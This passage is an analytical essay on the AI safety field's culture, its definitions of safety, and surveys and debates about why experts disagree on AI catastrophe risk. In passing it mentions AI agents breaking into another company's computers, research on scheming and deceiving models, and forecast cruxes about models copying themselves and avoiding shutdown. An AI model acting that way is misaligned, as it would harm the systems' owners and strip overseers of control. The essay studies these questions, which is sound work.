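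**Forums and career advice.** The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates about humanity's future on online forums and takes a job building language models. She then spends her evenings reading safety research on the same forums. Ahmed told the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that many real recruits had backgrounds in computing, mathematics, physics or philosophy and had read the same few books. Like newcomers to Fleck's thought collectives, they met the popular version of the field's ideas first.

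The forums also control who can speak. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, people can join the AI Alignment Forum only after gaining "significant trust" from existing members, and working professionally in alignment is not enough. This presumably keeps out cranks, but it will also keep out competent outsiders who find the forum's premises strange and so never write the kind of post that earns trust. Career advice also favours some kinds of people over others. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by someone inside the field, complains that the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives more attention to researchers than to people who build organisations.

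People who forecast AI learn to express a belief as a probability with a date attached, which makes the belief less vague. But a forecasting question needs an event that somebody can later check. "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" has a clear answer, although nobody would be left to check it if the answer were yes. To forecast "Do AI companies have too much influence over what people believe?", someone first has to replace influence with a thing they can count, such as market share, which changes the question.

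Researchers often post their work on forums without peer review, and others build on it within days. Marius Hobbhahn told the publication Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, so even a fast conference is too slow. Some risks are also easier to demonstrate in experiments than others. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, examines how technical experiments, such as stress tests and "existence proofs" that a behaviour is possible, make speculative risks about rogue AI tangible. A researcher who suspects that models deceive their developers can produce a striking result, for example, but it is harder to design an experiment showing that a company is accountable to nobody.

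In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes for analysis that changed its forecasts about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* gave the fund's estimate of 15 percent that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it had lost control of AGI. Anyone whose published analysis moved that estimate down to 7 percent or up to 35 percent would win $500,000. An entrant who thought loss of control was the wrong danger to study could compete for this prize only by expressing that view as a low probability.

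The study is better evidence of how ideas spread than of how many people believe them. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study other communities, so they cannot show that AI safety filters ideas more heavily than, say, economics does. Some of the filtering I have described is also inferred from the rules of a forum or a prize, because people who never posted left no record. Ahmed is openly critical of the field. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that philanthropic money places fellows in newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of influential figures in AI come from AI safety. The second claim would be easy to check, though whether a fifth is too many depends on one's view of AI safety.

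### A field narrower than its name

An AI safety researcher would probably say that the field tries to prevent harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call this the Safety Conception in *What Is AI Safety?*. They argue that it is the field's *manifest* concept, the one its members think they use, but often not its *operative* concept, the one that guides what they count as AI safety.

On the Safety Conception, research into biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation clearly belongs to AI safety. In practice, many researchers treat this work as marginal. They follow the Catastrophic Conception, on which the field exists to prevent catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence for this is mainly definitions and mission statements. According to its introduction, for example, the Alignment Forum exists foremost because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk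 civilisation has faced. An influential paper by researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defines safety research with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks".

Another narrow definition, the Engineering Conception, makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering. It would exclude much of the field's founding work, since Bostrom's argument about why machines might seek resources does not use engineering methods.

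Quotations are reasonable evidence that the narrower usage exists, but they do not measure how common it is. A count of what safety funders pay for would be more convincing.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think the broad definition is better because it explains why the field's existing topics belong together. Most technical safety work applies to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text. They also expect the broad definition to reduce harm more effectively by letting funders and policymakers judge each project on its merits.

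The obvious worry is that catastrophic risks would then get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it prevented the most harm. This is fair, but their comparison favors their imagined Safe Scenario by assuming that people in it rank projects by expected harm reduction. Real funders under a broad label might follow fashion, or fund whatever is easiest to measure. A field that concentrates on one rare, severe danger may also learn things that a general field would neglect.

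Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that even the Safety Conception leaves things out. Questions about who may legitimately hold power over AI do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. For example, a company might impose a very safe system on people who never authorised it to do so.

### The charge of insularity

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who work on existential risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the most influential approach to studying it, which they called techno-utopian, combined three views that few people hold together: transhumanism (the hope of using technology to surpass human limits), total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They objected that it mixed the study of how humanity might die out with a particular view of humanity's purpose.

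The mixture affects what counts as a disaster. Bostrom has included permanent technological stagnation among existential catastrophes, so a peaceful world that gave up advanced technology forever would qualify. Many people would call that a choice, and some might like to live in such a world. Cremer and Kemp proposed studying extinction separately from these ethical questions, bringing a wider range of people into the field, and making its policy advice more democratic. Cremer later wrote that the two had lost friends and collaborators in disputes over their paper, including disputes about whether it would lose them funding. This is one side's account, but it describes the pressure one would expect where a few donors pay for most of the work.

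Funding is concentrated. Transformer reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Researchers, funders and AI company staff often live in the same few cities and are often each other's friends and partners. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder, so the community is willing to fund some criticism of itself.

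Close ties between colleagues don't make their views wrong, and academics also marry each other. Cases where insularity seems to have damaged the research are stronger evidence of a problem. Specialists in language processing told Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, often rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. Transformer also quotes a team that compared studies of "scheming" AI with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, in which researchers read too much into their chimpanzees' behavior. The team wanted better evidence because it took the risk seriously.

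The comparison to an island can mislead, though, because *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* finds individual researchers with mixed credentials who connect the academic and commercial worlds. Peer review is a poor remedy for isolation at present. Transformer describes overworked computer scientists who hand their reviewing to ChatGPT. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes the more modest step of requiring safety researchers to document their work and disclose their testing so that outsiders could challenge it.

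### What an origin can prove

This history doesn't show that the worry about AI is mistaken. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*. If a ferry company tells you that a bridge is unsafe, you have reason to be suspicious, but you still have to inspect the bridge to find out whether the company is right.

Where experts' views come from affects how much weight their agreement deserves. Suppose 100 experts each estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and their errors have an average correlation of 0.3 because they read the same books and talk to the same people. By the standard formula, their estimates are as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *n* is the number of experts and *r* is the correlation. That is 100 / 30.7, or about three. The 0.3 is invented, but any sizeable correlation would make 100 estimates worth far fewer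 independent ones. The same is true of 100 sceptics who trained in the same department.

Defenders of the field can also point out that the worry has more than one source. Wiener and Good wrote decades before OpenAI existed, so they cannot have been advertising its products. Later, prominent academics came to share the concern, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to create modern AI. Ahmed herself told Overthink that ChatGPT's release made many formerly sceptical people on the fringes of these communities suddenly very concerned. She regards the release as a marketing stunt. But if people changed their minds after seeing what a system could do, they were responding to some evidence, and the canon of books cannot be the whole explanation. They may still have adopted the field's vocabulary because it was the most developed one available when they became alarmed.

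A further reply is that everyone else has an epistemic culture too, including AI ethics, the neighbouring field that concentrates on harms such as discrimination and surveillance. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), which draws on 75 interviews with researchers, developers, artists and activists, found that ethics work gained some legitimacy when it used numbers, automation or scholarly authority, but not when it relied on lived experience. The special issue that published Ahmed's study was also insular, since its editors told Hendrix that the contributors had peer-reviewed one another. Their excuse, which alignment researchers would recognise, was that mainstream reviewers disliked the subject and had discouraged them from writing about power.

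AI companies also have their own cultures. De and colleagues analysed 75 safety documents from three makers of AI chatbots and found that they spread responsibility across companies, users and governments while leaving it unclear who was accountable. The documents also presented the companies as proactive stewards of a technology whose risks needed constant monitoring. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff faced a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. This suggests a filter on claims about risk inside the company, which complicates the idea that AI safety's vocabulary spreads simply because companies find it useful.

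So the reply is effective against the claim that AI safety is uniquely biased, but it does nothing to correct the biases. It is a reason to look for assumptions in all three communities, and to be wary when any of them offers to supply the neutral description.

### Safety, security and pace

Governments borrow these terms and change them. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, described this as a sharper focus and said the institute's work would not change.

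If Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right, that may be close to the truth. "Safety" could have covered biased algorithms, but many people who used the word did not have them in mind, and the renaming made that exclusion official. It also changed how the danger was pictured, because a safety problem can arise by accident, while "security" usually suggests an enemy. Kyle spoke of protecting citizens from people who would use AI against them, a threat that, unlike the paperclip machine, has a clear villain.

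The word "pacing" spread in 2026 through a letter from AI company employees and "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That September, President Trump used a different image, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

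Calling a slowdown "pacing" can make it sound prudent, while calling it "braking" can make it sound like surrender. A runner who paces herself intends to finish the race, and may finish sooner for having held back early on, whereas a driver who brakes loses time. Companies can also accept "pace" more easily than "pause", the word used in a well-known open letter of 2023, because they can agree to pace themselves without saying how fast they mean to go.

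## What do experts who disagree about AI risk disagree about?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the chance is effectively zero. Field (2025) cites the two men in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to show how far apart experts are. The gap between their estimates doesn't show whether they expect different machines, mean different things by a catastrophe, or care about different outcomes.

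Researchers have used a questionnaire, eight weeks of moderated debate, and software that analyzes podcast interviews to investigate why experts disagree about AI risk.

### A tool or an agent

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 (about 10 percent) answered. He defined AGI for them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. He had a language model pick out the main objections in transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, then turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns give average ratings.

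| Statement, slightly shortened | View | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | – | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | – | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | – | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
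| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | – | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

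People who expected AIs to remain tools were also more likely to think the risks were overstated and to trust that AIs could be switched off, and they tended to want AGI sooner. Field describes this outlook as seeing AI as a controllable tool. He describes the rival outlook, which combines the two statements marked "Agent", as seeing AI as an uncontrollable agent.

The two views are looser than these names suggest. Field found them by checking which answers correlated, a method that groups beliefs, not people. Since 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. Those two answers don't contradict each other, but people who gave both don't fit either camp. The professions differed little on whether AIs will develop drives of their own, and far more on the off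 switch and on whether AGI is close enough to worry about.

The safety researchers' averages warrant extra caution. All nine are multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimal places, so they probably come from just seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

A few respondents had a different danger in mind. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another named slow harms to society, such as inequality and fake news. In response to the nine statements, either might have agreed that the risks of advanced AI are overstated, and so appeared to hold the tool view.

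### Does ignorance explain the sceptics?

Many of these experts did not know the safety literature. Only 21 percent knew *instrumental convergence* well or fairly well. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Another 63 percent had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.) For *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors, 23 percent knew the term well or fairly well and 58 percent had at most heard of it. For *coherent extrapolated volition*, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, the shares were 8 and 77 percent. Even the alignment problem was unfamiliar to a third of respondents. However, 41 percent were just as unfamiliar with Markov random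 fields, a topic from ordinary machine learning.

People who knew alignment terms worried more about AI risk. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5 percent of the variance in that belief. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing alignment research than from rejecting its premises.

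The correlation between knowing the AI safety literature and worrying about AI doesn't show that reading the literature makes experts worry, because it would also appear if worried experts were more likely to seek the literature out. Suppose that reading about AI safety never changes anyone's mind. Out of 100 experts, 20 are already worried about AI, and 12 of them look up the literature. Of the 80 who aren't worried, 8 come across it anyway. A survey would then find that 60 percent of the experts who know the literature are worried (12 of 20), compared with 10 percent of those who don't (8 of 80), even though reading caused none of the difference.

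Field's survey also included an experiment, which is better evidence because he assigned the reading at random. Respondents read one of three warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Their opinions barely moved, and the shifts were too small to show that any text had an effect. This counts a little against the idea that sceptics just need to read more. But each person read only a short extract, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text.

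A far longer trial of the same idea took place in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people together for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together under moderators, state each other's views fairly and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven were sceptics who had given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and similar specialists whom the organisers expected to say more than 10 percent. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants.

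For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, wrote on a private forum and talked in pairs by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Over that time, the median forecast probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent in the concerned group and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the sceptics. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

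By then each side could summarise the other's best arguments roughly as the other side would. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence and still thought catastrophe very unlikely, so their scepticism can't have come from not knowing the argument. But they may have been unusually hard to persuade, because the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly and argued well. Because of that selection, the gap between 20 and 0.12 percent doesn't show how far apart experts in general are.

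### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this project meant events, mostly due by 2030, whose outcomes would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones.

To score a crux, the organisers asked each person how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. They could use these answers and the person's overall forecast to calculate the forecast if the event didn't happen, because the overall forecast is the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each case is. In the report's example, Alice gives AI catastrophe a 20 percent chance. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her forecast to 28 percent. If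 that doesn't happen, her forecast must fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7 percent.

The *value of information* of a crux is the average size of these two changes, each weighted by how likely it is. The published figures fit a standard formula from information theory, in which the size of a move from forecast *q* to forecast *p* is

*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

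With base-10 logarithms, Alice's rise scores 0.0080 and her fall scores 0.0027, which gives a weighted average of 0.0045. The maximum score for any question is 0.217, which she would get from an oracle that told her whether the catastrophe will happen. Her crux scores only about 2 percent of that maximum, which is typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

A second score measured how much a crux would narrow the gap between two people. One of the highest-scoring cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5 percent on average, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

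The forecasts for a few cruxes show why the figure is so low. All the numbers below are group medians.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe forecast if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe forecast if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or similar finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
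| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% |

If METR found these abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, but only to 1 percent, which would barely narrow the gap of more than 20 points between the groups. The sceptics also thought the finding very unlikely, and to some extent they had to in order to be consistent. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 percent can't give more than a 10 percent chance to an event that would raise it to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. If METR found nothing, the concerned group's median would still be about 23 percent, because after seven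 years without the finding there would be seventy more in which things could go wrong.

If someone expects their forecast to move in a particular direction, they should already have moved it. So a gap between two people's forecasts can shrink on average only if each expects the evidence to surprise the other. That requires an event that both sides care about but predict differently, and the groups found few of these. Their predictions about the testing requirement differed sharply, at 80 and 10 percent, but neither group thought it had much to do with catastrophe. A theoretical solution to alignment would have greatly reassured the concerned group but would not have changed the sceptics' views.

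For each group, the most informative possible event by 2030 was a change of mind among people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain what evidence would change the minds of the superforecasters or the alignment researchers. The result is also close to what one would expect from Fleck's account of thought collectives.

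Nearly all of these cruxes have a 2030 deadline, so in 2026 it is too early to answer "no" to any of them. The Hugging Face incident is the sort of real-world demonstration that the sceptics said would impress them more than theory. It does not settle the METR question by itself, because breaking into another company's computers does not show that agents can survive attempts to shut them down. On testing, senators were still calling for mandatory audits in September 2026.

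In an earlier tournament that the institute ran, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five before the experts'. This favors the experts on the speed of progress, but it may not be much evidence about catastrophe, because both groups in the 2023 project already thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100.

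### A later deadline and more kinds of harm

The project defined existential catastrophe strictly. Humanity had to die out, or collapse so badly that for at least a million years the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. The collapse had to begin by 2100. A disaster that killed seven billion people and left the rest to rebuild would not have counted.

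Late in the project, the organisers asked about a longer period, a thousand years instead of 77, and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included extinction, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The median total probability was 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. The concerned group's forecast was a third higher than the sceptics', compared with more than 160 times as high on the earlier question.

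The question changed in two ways at once, and another forecast helps to separate their effects. The concerned group's median forecast for AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100 was 32 percent, and the sceptics' was 1 percent. Counting a less complete disaster therefore closed only part of the gap while the deadline stayed the same, though the comparison is imperfect because the question about deaths left out low well-being. The extra centuries probably explain most of the narrowing. When participants gave a year by which AI would have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the median was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. One sceptic, James, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

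Much of the apparent dispute about whether AI is dangerous was about when it would become dangerous. Several sceptics objected to being called unconcerned, and one said a 1 percent risk was high. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining difference to starting assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group began from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

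This result also shows that how divided the experts appear depends on the time period they are asked about. A journalist who saw only these 22 people's forecasts for 2100 would report two hostile camps, but their thousand-year forecasts alone would suggest a rough consensus that AI may well go badly.

### Taking the arguments apart

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined where the reasoning behind experts' forecasts diverges. They used language models to analyse the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, except for two they couldn't obtain. Fridman's interviews often last two or three hours, and his guests have included LeCun, Yampolskiy and many other prominent figures in AI.

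The models first summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. Two of them then independently broke each summary into conclusions and the premises that supported them, and a third compared the results and made the final decision. They sorted the premises into five types:

- *Factual* premises concern what is or has been the case. LeCun says that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history.
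- *Forecasts* concern what will happen. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, through a series of slightly smarter systems.
- *Causal* premises link a cause to an effect. If some AIs go rogue, he says, people can use good AIs against them.
- *Definitional* premises settle what something is or counts as. Yampolskiy treats permanent control of a superintelligence as a kind of perpetual motion machine.
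- *Evaluative* premises judge something good or bad. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, talking about the spread of AI personas on dating platforms, says that he values and prefers real human interaction.

The models also added implicit premises, the unstated steps an argument depends on. For example, Yampolskiy argues that guaranteeing safety would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

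They then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' and looked for claims that could not both be true. LeCun and Yampolskiy clashed on seven points. The models called a disagreement a *root* if it did not depend on any other, and a *derivative* if it would dissolve once the speakers had settled some root. In this case there were three roots:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
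- Can good AIs make the failures of rogue ones recoverable? (causal)
- Does the history of countermeasures apply to a disaster that allows no second chance? (factual)

The other four disagreements followed from the forecast about gradual progress. For example, LeCun compares AI safety to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it over decades. Whether that is a better comparison than the perpetual motion machine depends largely on whether engineers will have decades to refine AI.

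Across the whole debate on existential risk, the researchers compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and found disagreements in 7,477 pairs. For each type of premise, they compared its share of the roots of these disagreements with its share of all the premises in the two arguments. If people disagreed at random about the things they said, the two shares would match.

| Type | Share of root disagreements | Baseline | Difference in percentage points |
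|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% | −1.5 |

The guests talked about present facts more than anything else but disagreed about them much less than one would expect. They mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what. This fits the adversarial collaboration, where both sides expected powerful AI but disagreed about how soon it would come and what it would do.

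### Is the dispute really not a moral one?

Koçak and colleagues conclude that disagreement about AI risk is primarily causal and predictive, not moral. Their software can detect a clash of values when there is one. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, told Fridman that most conversations with it make users feel better. When her argument was compared with Huberman's preference for real people, the software found three disagreements, all evaluative. Across the debate on AI and human relationships, evaluative premises made up 30 percent of the roots of disagreement, compared with 11 percent in the debate on existential risk.

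For existential risk, though, the low figure depends on how the models separated root disagreements from those that derive from others. Of all the disagreements they found, 16.1 percent were evaluative, almost exactly the baseline. The share fell to 11.1 percent only after the models classified many of these disagreements as derivative. Two doctoral students checked arguments that the models had extracted earlier from their own summaries, and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but they did not check this classification. On the other hand, "evaluative" also includes disputes about what counts as good evidence, so strictly moral disagreement must be rarer than 11 percent.

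Unstated values pose a larger difficulty. Speakers left 42.5 percent of evaluative premises and 39.7 percent of definitional ones implicit, compared with 9 percent of factual premises and 5 percent of forecasts. Koçak and colleagues reply that their software recovers implicit premises, so it can still count disagreements over unstated values. They also cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support, since months of direct argument gave participants ample opportunity to reveal hidden values.

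The second reply is weak because the collaboration measured its central disagreement in probabilities, which could only show differences in prediction. Two people who both gave AI catastrophe a 20 percent chance would have appeared to agree completely, even if one thought extinction was the worst possible outcome and the other thought it was acceptable if intelligent successors replaced humanity.

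In the LeCun and Yampolskiy example, the models missed a value judgment that both speakers seem to leave unstated. The researchers remark that both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, which is surely right, but this is the researchers' own reading. The models extracted 15 premises from LeCun's argument and eight from Yampolskiy's, and none of them, stated or implicit, is evaluative. Each argument seems complete without an evaluative premise because nobody in the conversation needed to hear that extinction would be bad.

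Even if the models had added that premise to both arguments, the results would not have changed, because the software counts only claims that conflict. The method also ignores differences of emphasis. Two conclusions count as opposed only if one person could not hold both, so a guest who thinks extinction is the wrong thing to worry about may not count as disagreeing with one who thinks it likely. Andrew Ng, for instance, argued that talk of alignment distracts from immediate problems such as lost jobs. When the models compared this with the economist Paul Krugman's more relaxed view of automation, they found no premise on which the two men disagreed, because Ng was arguing about which problems deserve attention.

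These findings are consistent with the two sides arguing within a common frame, but they can't prove it. The researchers summarize the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy as whether people can keep advanced AI controllable as it develops. Neither man's extracted argument addresses *which* people should control it. This omission looks like a good candidate for the three-part test of a shared and optional assumption, but it may come from how the researchers divided up the subject rather than from anything the guests take for granted. Guests on the same podcast reached 138 conclusions about AI and the concentration of corporate and state power, 101 of them pessimistic. The software filed these under a separate topic and compared them with arguments about extinction only if a conclusion fell under both headings. Finding out what the guests assume would require asking them, or studying an exchange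 in which opponents answer each other at length, such as the published dispute over the scenario *AI 2027*.

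## Do the opposing camps share assumptions that none of them questions?

The podcast study could not detect premises that both sides share, but *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) looks for them directly. It compares texts from three opposing camps and concludes that each treats AI's future as already settled unless the world adopts its own remedy. If that is right, the camps share something like Bourdieu's doxa, a belief so taken for granted that nobody questions it, and their disagreement makes it harder to notice.

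### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Oldenburg and Papyshev call the things they compared *sociotechnical imaginaries*, a term from Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology at Harvard. In the definition they quote, these are "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. This excludes a vision held by only one person, a vision without support from a ministry, company or budget, and a vision that nobody acts out in speeches, laws or laboratories.

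Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea of imaginaries in 2009 by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented it as a dangerous force that a responsible state would contain, while South Korean officials presented it as a means of national development. An official would use a frame, in Entman's sense, to explain what had gone wrong at a reactor, and an imaginary to describe what sort of country the reactor was supposed to help build.

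The term fits AI manifestos only loosely. Some mostly describe a future to avoid, and one of the three that Oldenburg and Papyshev chose is the work of a single investor. Oldenburg and Papyshev also acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how such visions reach policymakers, though they see traces of the same thinking in national AI strategies. It is therefore safer to treat the three manifestos as written visions of the future that may or may not have institutions behind them.

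### Three manifestos

The text chosen for the existential-risk camp is *The Problem* (2025), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains why it expects superintelligence to kill everyone. The text for the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The third camp, critical AI scholars, studies present harms such as surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Its text is the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google.

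Oldenburg and Papyshev read each text along four dimensions, and the camps differ on all of them.

| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Survival, if the world stops superintelligence in time | Ever more energy, intelligence and abundance | Technology that serves marginalised communities, who may also refuse it |
| Social order and values | Safety first; AI labs are not serious enough, and everyone loses if they fail | Markets reward people who build things; regulators and sceptics get in the way | Communities help design research and get paid for it |
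| Role of science and technology | Can bring great progress, but slips out of human hands once AI does the science | The source of growth and the cure for every material problem | Political, and not always the answer |
| Who can change course | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs, if others leave them alone | Organised communities |

On the last dimension, however, Oldenburg and Papyshev also found what they call a common underlying assumption. MIRI predicts catastrophe, Andreessen predicts prosperity, and DAIR predicts deeper inequality. As Oldenburg and Papyshev read these camps, each holds that its forecast is bound to come true, or its hopes are bound to fail, unless people follow its recommendations.

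### Inevitable, or likely unless somebody acts?

People who make a forecast of this kind think catastrophe is very likely without the remedy and much less likely with it. Their forecast is conditional, whereas people who believe catastrophe is inevitable think it is almost certain with or without the remedy. A surgeon makes a conditional forecast when she tells you that your appendix will burst unless she removes it.

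MIRI's text is conditional in the same way. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent without an aggressive policy response soon, and they state in the title of their last chapter that catastrophe "can be averted". They are also uncertain about timing. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

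Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge the "unless" in the manifestos' predictions, but by their standard almost anyone who recommends anything is a determinist. They themselves write that effective AI governance requires people to reject deterministic narratives, which otherwise limit the range of policies, and one could call that determinism too. Manifestos are written to tell readers that things will go badly unless they act, so choosing to study manifestos made this finding likely from the start.

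The case against DAIR is the weakest. Its research philosophy consists of seven principles for doing research, including community, redistribution and imagination, and resembles a code of conduct more than a forecast. Oldenburg and Papyshev's paragraphs on DAIR's determinism never quote it. On its website, DAIR says that AI "is not inevitable, its harms are preventable". An organisation can still rely on a belief it denies, but a critic who claims this has to show where it does so.

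Andreessen comes closest to believing that progress is inevitable. Jones (2023) noted in Fortune that Andreessen regards the eventual settlement of other planets as certain. But he also treats regulators and pessimists as enemies who could hold progress back, and if he thought they were bound to lose, he would have had little reason to write a manifesto.

A single text also can't represent a whole camp. MIRI's estimate of 90 percent is far from the "more than 10 percent" that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives for the next decade, though both would normally be counted in the existential-risk camp. Oldenburg and Papyshev reasonably call their study a snapshot, but they draw a conclusion about the camps as a whole.

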